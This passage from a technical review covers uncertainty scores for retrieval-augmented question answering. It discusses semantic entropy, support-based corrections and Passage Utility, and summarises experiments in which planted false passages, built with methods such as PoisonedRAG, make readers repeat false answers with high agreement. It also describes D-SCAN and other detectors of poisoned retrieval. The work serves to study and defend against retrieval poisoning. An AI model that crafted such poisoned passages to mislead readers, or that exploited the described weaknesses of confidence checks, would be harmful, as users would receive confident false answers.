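where the sum covers all pairs, including each answer with itself. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and others 0, the Everest example has 7² + 2² + 1² = 54 matching pairs out of 100, and the score is 0.46. With real answers, "Everest" and "Everest, in Nepal" might have a similarity of 0.8 and count as a near match. Another score from the same work, the sum of eigenvalues, acts as a continuous count of the groups and would be 3 here.

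Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata describe a question about the Oscar nominations of *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. The reader correctly answered "Eight Oscar nominations", and all ten samples contained the number eight. But some added the film's one win or the name of the ceremony, so the NLI model split them into five groups, with an entropy of 1.56. That is almost twice the entropy of the Everest example, where three of the ten answers were wrong.

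The opposite error, in which the samples agree on a wrong answer, is more serious. Another question was which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in September 1888. The answer is *National Geographic*, but the model answered *The Yellow Book*, a British literary periodical described in one of the retrieved passages, in every sample. Because all the samples fell into one group, the entropy was zero.

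### Passages make samples agree

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested how retrieval affects these scores. (Soudani and Hasibi also worked on R2C.) They used about 3,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as readers. They computed the scores from ten sampled answers per question and used exact match to check whether the reader's most likely answer was right.

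They compared retrievers of very different quality. The weakest picked a random document from the collection, and an ideal one always supplied a document known to contain the answer. The three in between were BM25, which matches keywords; Contriever, which compares vectors; and BM25 followed by a reranker. The table shows the average degree score on PopQA, where lower values mean more agreement.

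| Reader | No document | Random | BM25 | Contriever | Reranker | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With Mistral-7B, a random document produced as much agreement as a real search. Soudani and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores fall when the model gets any document, relevant or not. There are a few exceptions. On TriviaQA, for example, a random document slightly raised Llama-2's semantic entropy.

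The change of prompt may explain part of the fall. The prompt with a document required the reader to answer and limited the answer to ten tokens, while the prompt without one only included an instruction to answer the question. Short answers have fewer ways to differ, so agreement might have risen even with an empty document. A control with the same instructions and no document would have measured this effect.

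The scores also tended to be worse at identifying wrong answers when the reader had documents, except with the ideal retriever. With Llama-2 and Contriever, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.675 on Natural Questions, 0.734 on TriviaQA and 0.638 on PopQA. These are clearly better than chance, but on PopQA a wrong answer would still have lower entropy than a right one in more than a third of comparisons.

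### Five rules for a good score

To explain the poor results, Soudani and colleagues proposed five rules, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when the reader gets a document. Each rule compares the answer without the document to the answer with it. The table also gives Llama-2's average semantic entropy before and after the document is added. The first four rows use documents retrieved with BM25, and the last uses random documents.

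| Answer | Document | Uncertainty should | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 4.66 → 3.93 | 3.64 → 3.41 |
| 2. Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 5.63 → 4.99 | 4.72 → 4.46 |
| 3. Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.61 → 3.59 | 4.97 → 3.35 |
| 4. Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.90 → 4.46 | 4.16 → 4.31 |
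| 5. Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | 5.25 → 5.47 | 3.86 → 4.16 |

These values exceed 2.30, the maximum for ten samples in the simple version, because Soudani and colleagues use a different formula, which averages the negative logarithm of each group's score. The values are therefore comparable only with one another.

In most settings, existing scores satisfied only rules 1 and 3. This is weaker evidence in their favour than it seems, because a score that fell after every retrieval would satisfy both rules. Only the rules that require a score to rise can test whether it responds to the document's content.

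Rule 4 covers the most worrying case, in which the reader would have been right without retrieval. On Natural Questions with BM25, semantic entropy fell from 4.899 to 4.457 on average when retrieval turned a right answer wrong, meaning that the sampled answers became more consistent. A second version of the test used an NLI model instead of reference answers to determine which answers the document supported, and entropy fell from 5.476 to 4.683. On TriviaQA, entropy rose from 4.160 to 4.312 when a right answer became wrong, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

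Semantic entropy should rise when a right answer becomes wrong, but averages don't show how often it does. With Contriever, it rose in 36% of these cases on Natural Questions, 55% on TriviaQA and 29% on PopQA.

A score that breaks these rules can still be useful. An operator of a RAG system usually compares answers that were all generated with documents, and among those the wrong ones still had higher scores on average. On Natural Questions with BM25, right answers averaged 3.93 if retrieval had left them unchanged and 3.59 if it had corrected them. Wrong answers averaged 4.99 if retrieval had left them unchanged and 4.46 if they had replaced right ones. On PopQA the gap was much smaller, with right answers averaging 3.21 and 3.02 and wrong ones about 3.55. The drop in scores with retrieval matters most to someone who sets a threshold without retrieval and keeps it after adding retrieval.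 A threshold of 4.8 would have flagged the average right answer that retrieval later spoiled, but not the average wrong answer that replaced it.

### When the document is false

Soudani and colleagues state the two assumptions behind the rules: the document is factually correct, and it contains no contradictory information about the question. Corrupted retrieval violates the first assumption and often the second.

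In the library example, a vandal changed the page from 1911 to 1931. If the reader would have answered "1911" from memory but now answers "1931", the document contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, so rule 3 requires uncertainty to fall. If the reader keeps "1911", rule 2 requires uncertainty to rise. A score that followed the rules perfectly would therefore indicate more confidence when the vandal misled the reader than when he didn't. None of the rules would apply if the reader had both the altered page and an accurate newspaper report.

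The experiments don't test the assumptions either. In the version with reference answers, a document counts as contradicting any wrong answer and supporting any right one, whatever it contains. BM25 will sometimes have returned a misleading document that supported the reader's new, wrong answer. If uncertainty then falls, the test records a violation of rule 4, although rule 3, applied to the document itself, requires uncertainty to fall. The NLI version takes the document's content into account, but it counts a neutral document as supporting the answer.

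### Adjusting the score for support

Soudani and colleagues also used their rules to design a correction for existing scores. It multiplies the old score by (k₄ − α), where

α = k₁ × E + k₂ × S_old + k₃ × S_new.

E measures how closely the answer given with the document matches the answer given without it. S_old and S_new measure how well the document supports each answer. The most successful version computed S with MiniCheck, a model trained to check whether a text supports a sentence. Using 300 validation questions per dataset, a search set the weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and k₄ to 1.20.

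If the two answers match and the document fully supports them, the multiplier is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20, which cuts the uncertainty to a fifth. If the answers differ and the document supports neither, the multiplier is 1.20, which raises the uncertainty by 20%. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy with Contriever before and after this correction.

| Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
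|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.657 → 0.697 | 0.788 → 0.777 | 0.685 → 0.701 |

AUROC improved substantially with Llama-2 but less with Mistral-7B, where it fell slightly on TriviaQA. That drop is a counterexample to Soudani and colleagues' argument that AUROC improves as more cases satisfy the rules, because the share of cases satisfying rules 1, 2 and 4 increased and the share satisfying rule 3 fell only a little.

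Since k₃ is much larger than k₁ and k₂, the correction depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer. The main results always apply the correction to an existing uncertainty score, so they don't separate the contribution of sampling from that of the support check, and MiniCheck alone might have done nearly as well.

This correction is reasonable when documents are nearly always accurate, but it makes a planted document more dangerous. In the example of the vandalised page, if the reader switches from "1911" to "1931" and the page fully supports "1931", the multiplier is 0.30. If the reader keeps the true answer despite the page, the multiplier is 1.15. A raw score of 0.8 therefore becomes 0.24 for the false answer and 0.92 for the true one.

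### Predicting whether a passage will help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tried to predict errors without sampling at all. Their method, Passage Utility, trains a small model to estimate how useful a passage is to a particular reader. To make the training data, they gave the reader one passage at a time, so it produced isolated answers, and gave each passage a utility of

v = (a + e)/2.

Here a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and e is an NLI model's estimate of the probability that the passage supports the answer. A passage that led to a right answer with e = 0.9 has a utility of 0.95. If the passage was unhelpful, with e = 0.1, but the reader answered correctly from memory, the utility is 0.55.

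The small model learns mainly to rank passages for the same question, with a second training signal for whether the answer was right. For a new question, it scores each of the five retrieved passages. The system takes the highest score as its confidence in the answer, so one high-scoring passage is enough for high confidence, whatever the other four contain.

The table compares Passage Utility with three other methods by AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Perplexity uses only the token probabilities of a single answer. In this version of P(true), the reader judges its main answer with ten sampled answers also in its input. RefuNQ includes questions about things that don't exist, such as who does the voice-over in "the Requirtion".

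| Reader and score | RefuNQ | SQuAD | WebQuestions | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-9B, semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B, P(true) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemma2-9B, Passage Utility | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
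| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, P(true) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Passage Utility | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Each dataset had 400 test questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Passage Utility beats semantic entropy by much more than that in most columns, and by the most on RefuNQ. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that a reader can confidently produce an answer about something that doesn't exist and then fail to identify the answer as wrong.

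Semantic entropy compares ten additional sampled answers with each other, while perplexity uses only the token probabilities of the first answer. Semantic entropy did no better overall than perplexity with Llama-3.1, but sampling helped on every dataset with Gemma2.

The average length of the sampled answers, an even simpler measure, was also competitive. On the development questions from PopQA, its AUROC was 0.84 with Llama-3.1 and 0.81 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.81 and 0.76 for semantic entropy. Long answers may often be hedges or refusals, since the prompt asked for short ones. This benchmark counts refusals as wrong, even when no passage contains the answer. A reader that refuses ten times in the same way therefore has low semantic entropy on an answer scored as wrong, which probably lowers the measured AUROC of semantic entropy somewhat.

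Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also compared Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most scores based on token probabilities or sampling were noticeably worse at predicting wrong answers with the largest model, although P(true) improved. The largest model made fewer mistakes but was more confident in them. All these models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the drop with the largest model suggests that results for sampling may not carry over to stronger models.

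### The cost of each method

With ten samples, semantic entropy needs 11 runs of the reader, including the one for the main answer, and up to 45 comparisons between answers. P(true) needs the same 11 runs plus one more, whose prompt is very long because it includes 20 worked examples. Passage Utility needs five runs of a BERT-sized model, which is far smaller than the reader.

The test takes little compute to run, but training the predictor it relies on takes a lot. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each reader and nearly every dataset. For Gemma2 on Natural Questions, they used half of the 79,168 training questions with five passages each, so the reader had to produce nearly 200,000 answers, which a 72-billion-parameter model then judged. An operator who changes the reader would have to repeat the training. Training also requires questions with known answers,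 which a company may not have for its own documents.

The predictor often performs worse on datasets it was not trained on. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained it on SQuAD and tested it elsewhere with Gemma2, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on Natural Questions, from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions and from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA, but stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA. The lower WebQuestions and PopQA scores equal those of semantic entropy, which needs no training. The RefuNQ score of 0.81 also came from a predictor trained on SQuAD, so the method's largest advantage remained when the dataset changed.

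Passage Utility uses only the text of the question and passage, so it can't independently check facts. On the magazine question, it gave high scores to passages about *The Yellow Book* and another magazine, which shared many words with the question but did not concern *National Geographic*. An attacker could plausibly get a high score in the same way by writing a passage that clearly answers the question, but these tests used ordinary Wikipedia passages and can't confirm this.

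### URAG: counting the options a model can't rule out

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) turns tasks from health, programming, science, mathematics and general text into multiple-choice questions. It measures uncertainty by counting the options that remain plausible according to the probabilities the reader assigns. The benchmark tests whether retrieval makes a reader's confidence more reliable, but not whether repeated answers agree, because it doesn't sample answers.

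Nguyen and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide which options remain plausible. They take a set of questions with known answers and find a probability cut-off that would keep the right option for a chosen share of the questions, around 90% in most of their results. If the cut-off is 0.15, a reader that assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 to four options keeps two of them, while one that assigns 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 keeps three. The benchmark averages the number of options kept under this rule and under a second one that adds up probabilities from the most likely option down.

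The table compares Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval and with plain RAG on five of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with RAG | Options without retrieval | Options with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA (code repositories) | 21% | 76% | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| DialFact (claims in conversation) | 47% | 72% | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
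| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 34% | 40% | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| ODEX (programming) | 88% | 86% | 1.66 | 1.69 |

The number of plausible options fell when retrieval improved accuracy by a large amount, but not when the gains were smaller. On HealthVer, accuracy rose by nine points while the number of options stayed almost the same. Nguyen and colleagues looked separately at the HealthVer questions that the reader got wrong without retrieval. Retrieval corrected some of those answers, but the uncertainty on them hardly changed.

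Across eight RAG methods, the benchmark found a correlation of −0.76 between average accuracy and average uncertainty. The correlation depends heavily on FiD, the older reader from the CAR experiments, which had by far the lowest accuracy (31%) and the highest uncertainty. The published averages for the other seven methods give a correlation of only about −0.3, which is weaker evidence that confident systems are accurate.

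Some correlation also follows from the method. If a system often assigns a low probability to the right option, the cut-off must be lower to keep that option 90% of the time, so more wrong options stay in the set. A correlation across systems also doesn't establish that a given system's confident answers are more accurate than its uncertain ones. That comparison within a single system is the one that matters for a warning signal, and semantic entropy and Passage Utility were tested on it.

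REPLUG had the second-highest uncertainty, with 3.36 options on average, although its accuracy of about 62% was close to that of plain RAG. It runs the reader on each passage separately and combines the resulting probabilities, much as RobustRAG's decoding aggregation does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high uncertainty to disagreement between passages. If they are right, processing passages separately preserves disagreement that tends to be lost when the reader gets them all at once. But many of the disagreeing passages may be irrelevant, which would make the signal noisy.

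### Ten irrelevant documents

Nguyen and colleagues also tested noisy retrieval on LCA, DialFact and ODEX. Each time a method retrieved ten documents, they added ten more at random from the collection, so that half of the evidence was irrelevant.

On ODEX, where the reader is right 88% of the time without retrieval, the extra documents made little difference. On LCA and DialFact, most methods became both less accurate and less certain, as one would want from a warning signal. This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, where Nguyen and colleagues write that the link between accuracy and uncertainty breaks down under retrieval noise.

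This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a random document can make samples agree more, but the two experiments differ. Soudani and colleagues gave the reader a random document where it previously had none, and also changed the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues added random documents to relevant ones, which made the useful evidence harder to find. Neither experiment used planted false documents, which give the reader a definite rival answer to repeat, as random documents rarely do.

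Confidence scores can also mislead the reader model that produced them. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues told the model how confident it had been in each option on a first attempt, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. They kept the documents and options the same. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose for most methods, so feeding a system's confidence scores back into the prompt adds another source of error.

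### Supported by the passages, or true

Several of these methods treat support from a passage as a sign that the answer is right. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) treat support and truth as separate properties. They call an answer faithful if the retrieved passages entail it and factual if it is true. The library's opening year gives an example of each combination.

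| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passages | "1911", from an accurate page | "1931", from the altered page |
| Not supported | "1911", from memory, despite the altered page | "1921", which appears nowhere |

A check for faithfulness alone would accept "1931" and reject the right answer from memory. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, instead estimates the probability that an answer is true in two parts:

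P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

FRANQ uses a model called AlignScore to estimate the probability that the answer is faithful. For short answers, its estimate comes from semantic entropy in the faithful case and from the sum of eigenvalues in the unfaithful case. Long answers contain many claims, so FRANQ splits them into single claims. For the unfaithful case, it then removes the passages from the prompt and measures the probability that the reader model assigns to the same words from its parametric knowledge alone.

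These raw scores aren't probabilities, so Fadeeva and colleagues calibrate them on training questions with known answers. They prefer to calibrate the faithful estimate on faithful answers only and the unfaithful estimate on the rest. Low entropy can then mean different things depending on whether the passages support the answer.

Suppose an answer has a 0.9 probability of being faithful to the retrieved text, and its calibrated probability of being true is 0.8 if faithful and 0.3 if not. FRANQ estimates the probability that it is true as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Now suppose a second answer is unsupported, with a faithfulness probability of 0.1, but the reader model answers reliably on the subject without the text, and the estimate for the unfaithful case is 0.9. FRANQ gives this answer 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89, whereas a method that only checked for support would reject it.

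Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, and on a new set of long answers. They report that it detected factual errors more accurately than existing methods. The long answers were hard to label. A version of GPT-4o with web search was right about 90% of the time when it called a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it called one false or unverifiable. People then reviewed the doubtful labels, which raised the labels' overall accuracy from 78% to 91% for one of the readers.

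The formula allows for false passages, since an answer can be faithful to a passage and still be untrue, but it is difficult to estimate how often that happens. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the part for faithful answers mainly to detect when a reader picks the wrong name out of an accurate passage. For short answers, they estimate this part from samples that all use the same passages, and they calibrate it on training questions with ordinary Wikipedia retrieval, where supported answers are usually true.

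If the reader gives "1931" in all ten samples from the altered page, AlignScore rates the answer as faithful, and the semantic entropy is as low as it would be for "1911" from an accurate page. FRANQ would then give the two answers nearly the same probability of being true. Telling them apart would require information about the page itself or a second source.

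## Experiments with planted false passages: whether confidence falls

Ordinary Wikipedia retrieval seldom gives a reader a clear false statement like the one on the vandalised library page, so researchers have to plant one to test how confidence responds. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that confidence usually stayed high or rose when false passages dominated the evidence. It fell in some experiments where the reader also had an accurate passage on the point.

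### Poisoned answers that agree more than clean ones

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from 2Wiki, which require facts from more than one article. They gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each question. For the poisoned version, they replaced two of the five with passages made with the PoisonedRAG method to support a chosen false answer. They sampled ten answers each time.

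They measured confidence as the average probability of the generated tokens,

P_mean = (1/T) × Σ P(y_t | y_<t, X),

where X is the retrieved text, y_t is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. Poisoned answers had higher averages than clean ones, with less variation. The ten samples also resembled each other more closely. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence". An operator who treated disagreement as a warning would, on average, have trusted the poisoned answers more than the clean ones.

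This result appears only as plots of the distributions, with no AUROC for consistency alone, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. Very high agreement would be a good sign of an attack, at least on these questions, if the two distributions barely overlap, but agreement would be almost useless for detecting poisoning if they overlap heavily.

The experiment also lacks a control that plants two passages stating the true answer. Those passages could have raised confidence just as much as the false ones, in which case the effect has little to do with falsehood. The false passages state an answer outright, which five ordinary passages retrieved for a two-step question may not do, and a model without a direct answer might well spread its guesses across several answers.

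### How one passage narrows the answers

A passage that states an answer outright makes the reader more likely to give that answer. Suppose that without any passage, the reader dates the library's opening to 1911 with probability 0.5, 1904 with 0.2, 1921 with 0.2 and 1899 with 0.1. Two samples then match 34% of the time. Given the altered page, the reader might answer "1931" with probability 0.95 and "1911" with 0.05. Two samples would then match about 90% of the time, and all ten samples would be "1931" in about 60% of cases. An accurate page would narrow the answers to "1911" in the same way. Agreement would fall only if the prompt also contained an accurate page with a similar influence on the reader. If the two years were equally likely, two samples would match half the time.

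Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found this narrowing in three other models, with 9, 12 and 7 billion parameters. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but misleading context. Each model answered every question 15 times with no context, 15 times with correct context and 15 times with the misleading context. Without context, the share of right answers varied widely from question to question. With misleading context, it was close to zero for many questions.

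On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without context but mostly got wrong with the misleading text, the uncertainty scores became lower and less spread out. Ideally, they would have risen, because the text contradicted the answers the model had mostly given without it.

Their score is an unusual one, however. It takes the K highest logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) and calculates

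EU = K ÷ Σ (a_k + 1),

where a_k is the k-th highest logit. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this score but leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The comparison also used only the most confident tokens in each answer, which may simply be words copied from the context. The near-zero share of right answers is stronger evidence, though 15 wrong answers needn't all be the same wrong answer.

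### Very high agreement as an alarm

Even if poisoned answers agree more than clean ones, an operator who treated very high agreement as a warning would get constant false alarms from easy questions. A model asked ten times for the capital of France will give the same answer each time, whether or not anyone has attacked the collection.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025; not the PRA-RAG group) provides evidence on how common full agreement is in models without retrieval. An error counted as self-consistent if the main answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88, and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46. If every self-consistent error had zero entropy, an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of correct answers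 did too.

Reversing the score, so that low entropy counts as suspicious, would only raise the result from 0.46 to 0.54. The most favourable of the eight combinations of model and dataset, Mistral-12B on SciQ, would reach 0.64. These errors came from the models' own knowledge, so the figures might differ for poisoned retrieval, but correct answers with low entropy would still cause false alarms.

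A jump in agreement after retrieval isn't a good sign of unreliable text either. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, correct context also reduced uncertainty on questions the models had previously got wrong, which is what retrieval is supposed to do.

Asking a second model the same question can expose some self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. A second model would probably help less against poisoning, because both models would receive the same false passages.

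### Clean, mixed and misleading passages

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages for each of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. None, one, two or all three of the passages were false. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false passages, with instructions to contradict the right answer subtly in the style of Wikipedia. She instructed both models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted when they answered the questions.

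Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and Llama 49. The table shows how often each model got those same questions wrong when it had passages.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of these losses also occurred with clean passages. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 known answers with no false passages and 42 with three, so the false passages account for about 14. Llama's percentages fit a total of 48 questions rather than 49, which would mean its losses rose from 20 to 27. The clean passages came from an automatic keyword search, and nobody checked that each one answered its question. Yigit-Sert reports accuracy over all 100 questions only as a curve, which fell for both models as the share of false passages grew. The differences between conditions were statistically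 significant.

To measure confidence, she graded the wording of wrong answers by hand, with 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive. With one false passage, wrong answers scored on average 1.17 points higher than with clean passages for GPT-4o and 0.87 points higher for Llama. With three, they scored about 1.6 points higher for both models. She gives no figure for two false passages.

These are large increases on a two-point scale. They also mean that wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so at least six in ten were hedged. Since any answer that failed to state the right fact counted as wrong, many may have been remarks that the passages didn't contain the answer. The false passages then gave the model something definite to say. In one example, a reader that had correctly said the human brain has about 86 billion neurons stated flatly that it has 97 billion.

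This is a danger for users, who may find a firm false answer more convincing than a vague one. The result doesn't show whether confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, because Yigit-Sert didn't grade the right answers. Assertive wording also doesn't imply that repeated samples would agree.

### Mixed evidence that lowers confidence

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of falling confidence. The study used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered with no document, one document, or both documents in either order. The study defined confidence as the higher of the probabilities for "yes" and "no".

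The table gives averages over the six models. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Documents | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| False only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct, then false | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
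| False, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

Adding the false document to the correct one lowered average confidence in all six models. The mean fall was 0.048 with the correct document first and 0.060 with the false one first. Confidence fell most in Qwen3.5-9B, by just over 0.10 in both orders. In Qwen3-4B, it fell by 0.005 and 0.017.

Confidence also still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the documents conflicted. It did so better with the correct document first than with no documents. Even with the false document first, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 7.6 points.

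These results are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues because the clean prompts differed. Han's already contained a document that answered the question, so adding a false one could weaken a well-supported answer. Many of Ren's may have had no such document, in which case the planted passages would have supplied an answer the reader lacked.

The models in Han's study also don't seem to have reacted to conflict between documents in itself. If they had, adding the correct document to the false one should have lowered confidence too. Instead, average confidence changed by less than 0.01, rising with the documents in one order and falling with them in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that uncertainty often depends on which document dominates the answer. When the models had only the false document, confidence didn't help identify errors, and answering only the questions on which the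 models were more confident made accuracy slightly worse.

In practice, an operator sees one confidence value and doesn't know what it would have been without the false document. A fall of 0.05 that is easy to measure across 920 questions is therefore hard to recognise in a single answer.

Running a model with the documents in both orders may reveal a conflict that its confidence in a single answer doesn't. Reversing the order changed the answer to between 11% and 25% of questions, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability of almost 1 when the correct document came first, and "no" with a probability of almost 1 when it came second. Han and colleagues measured these reversals as a weakness and didn't test whether they could be used to detect unreliable text. Such a test would need to measure how often answers also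 change when two accurate documents swap places.

Instead, they trained a classifier to predict when a model would be confidently wrong and subtracted its risk estimate from the model's confidence. When the system answered about half of the questions, its accuracy was higher than with confidence alone, by 20.4 points when the model was given only the false document and by 10.4 points when the false document came first. But they trained a separate classifier for each condition, using labelled examples from that condition, and a deployed system wouldn't know which condition it was in. Another version, trained to predict a drop in confidence relative to when the model was given only the correct document, did worse than confidence alone in both conditions.

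### Stated confidence and refusals

The result may also depend on how researchers ask about confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence as a percentage. They compared a prompt containing one correct passage with a prompt that also contained two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the added passages supported a false answer, stated confidence stayed about the same, but the models' calibration and their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones got worse. When the added passages were irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, stated confidence rose.

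Confidence didn't fall in this experiment, even though the correct passage was present throughout, as in Han's main comparison. This could be because the experiment measured confidence with stated percentages instead of token probabilities, included two false passages and only one correct one, or used open-ended questions. Recording both kinds of confidence for the same answers could separate the first explanation from the other two.

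Refusals can also rise with poisoning. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, edited up to three passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. Fasolino instructed the reader, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from the passages and otherwise reply "Not enough information". The table groups the results by the number of passages the editing rules actually changed.

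| Passages changed | Reader declines to commit | Answer repeats a false value | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 34.8% | 10.8% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 23.5% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 15.2% | 72.0% |

The refusal rate doubles, as an operator would want. But a refusal may only mean that retrieval failed, because the reader also refused in all 147 runs with accurate passages on an irrelevant topic. A refusal also doesn't mean that the reader rejected the false text, because the reader declined to commit in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value.

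The rows contain different mixes of questions, which may account for some of the increase. The rules could edit only passages with a suitable name, number or verb, and the zero row consists of cases where no passage had one. In a separate test with clean passages for every question, the refusal rate was 12.2%, well below the zero row's 31.3%. The whole experiment used 37 distinct questions.

### D-SCAN: attention instead of answers

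Because agreement pointed the wrong way in their experiment, Ren and colleagues looked inside the reader. When a language model generates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the weights that the generated answer gives to each passage and divides by the passage's length L_k:

Attn(D_k) = (1/L_k) × Σ_t Σ_j α_tj.

Here α_tj is the attention weight from answer token t to token j of passage D_k. Dividing each passage's result by the total over all passages gives shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares, calculated with the same formula as the entropy of grouped answers, measures how evenly the reader spreads its attention. Five equal shares have an entropy of 1.61. If two planted passages take 0.4 each and the other three take 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.26. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy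 in poisoned cases and call this "attention collapse". D-SCAN feeds this measure and others, including some for individual tokens, into a linear classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting poisoned retrieval, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases. RevPRAG and ReDeEP also use a model's internal signals. In the last two rows, a language model judges each case without training for the task.

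| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten samples | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one sample | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| ReDeEP | 0.840 | 0.795 | 0.767 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.525 |

D-SCAN performed best on all three datasets and did fairly well with only one generated answer. It was better at detecting attacks that changed the answer, but it also detected some that didn't, which is an advantage over methods that only flag wrong answers. However, Qwen2.5-7B came within 0.02 of D-SCAN's one-answer version on 2Wiki and HotpotQA without access to the reader model's attention.

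Ren and colleagues describe attention across passages as the dominant signal, but their tests only partly support this. On 2Wiki, removing the passage-level measures hurt most, lowering AUROC to 0.810. On HotpotQA, removing the token-level measures lowered AUROC more, to 0.746, compared with 0.798 when the passage-level measures were removed.

An operator needs the reader model's attention weights to use D-SCAN, which rules out most commercial models. Training D-SCAN also requires labelled examples of attacks. The published tests used the same attack method for training and testing, always with two false passages out of five, so they don't show how well it would detect a different attack.

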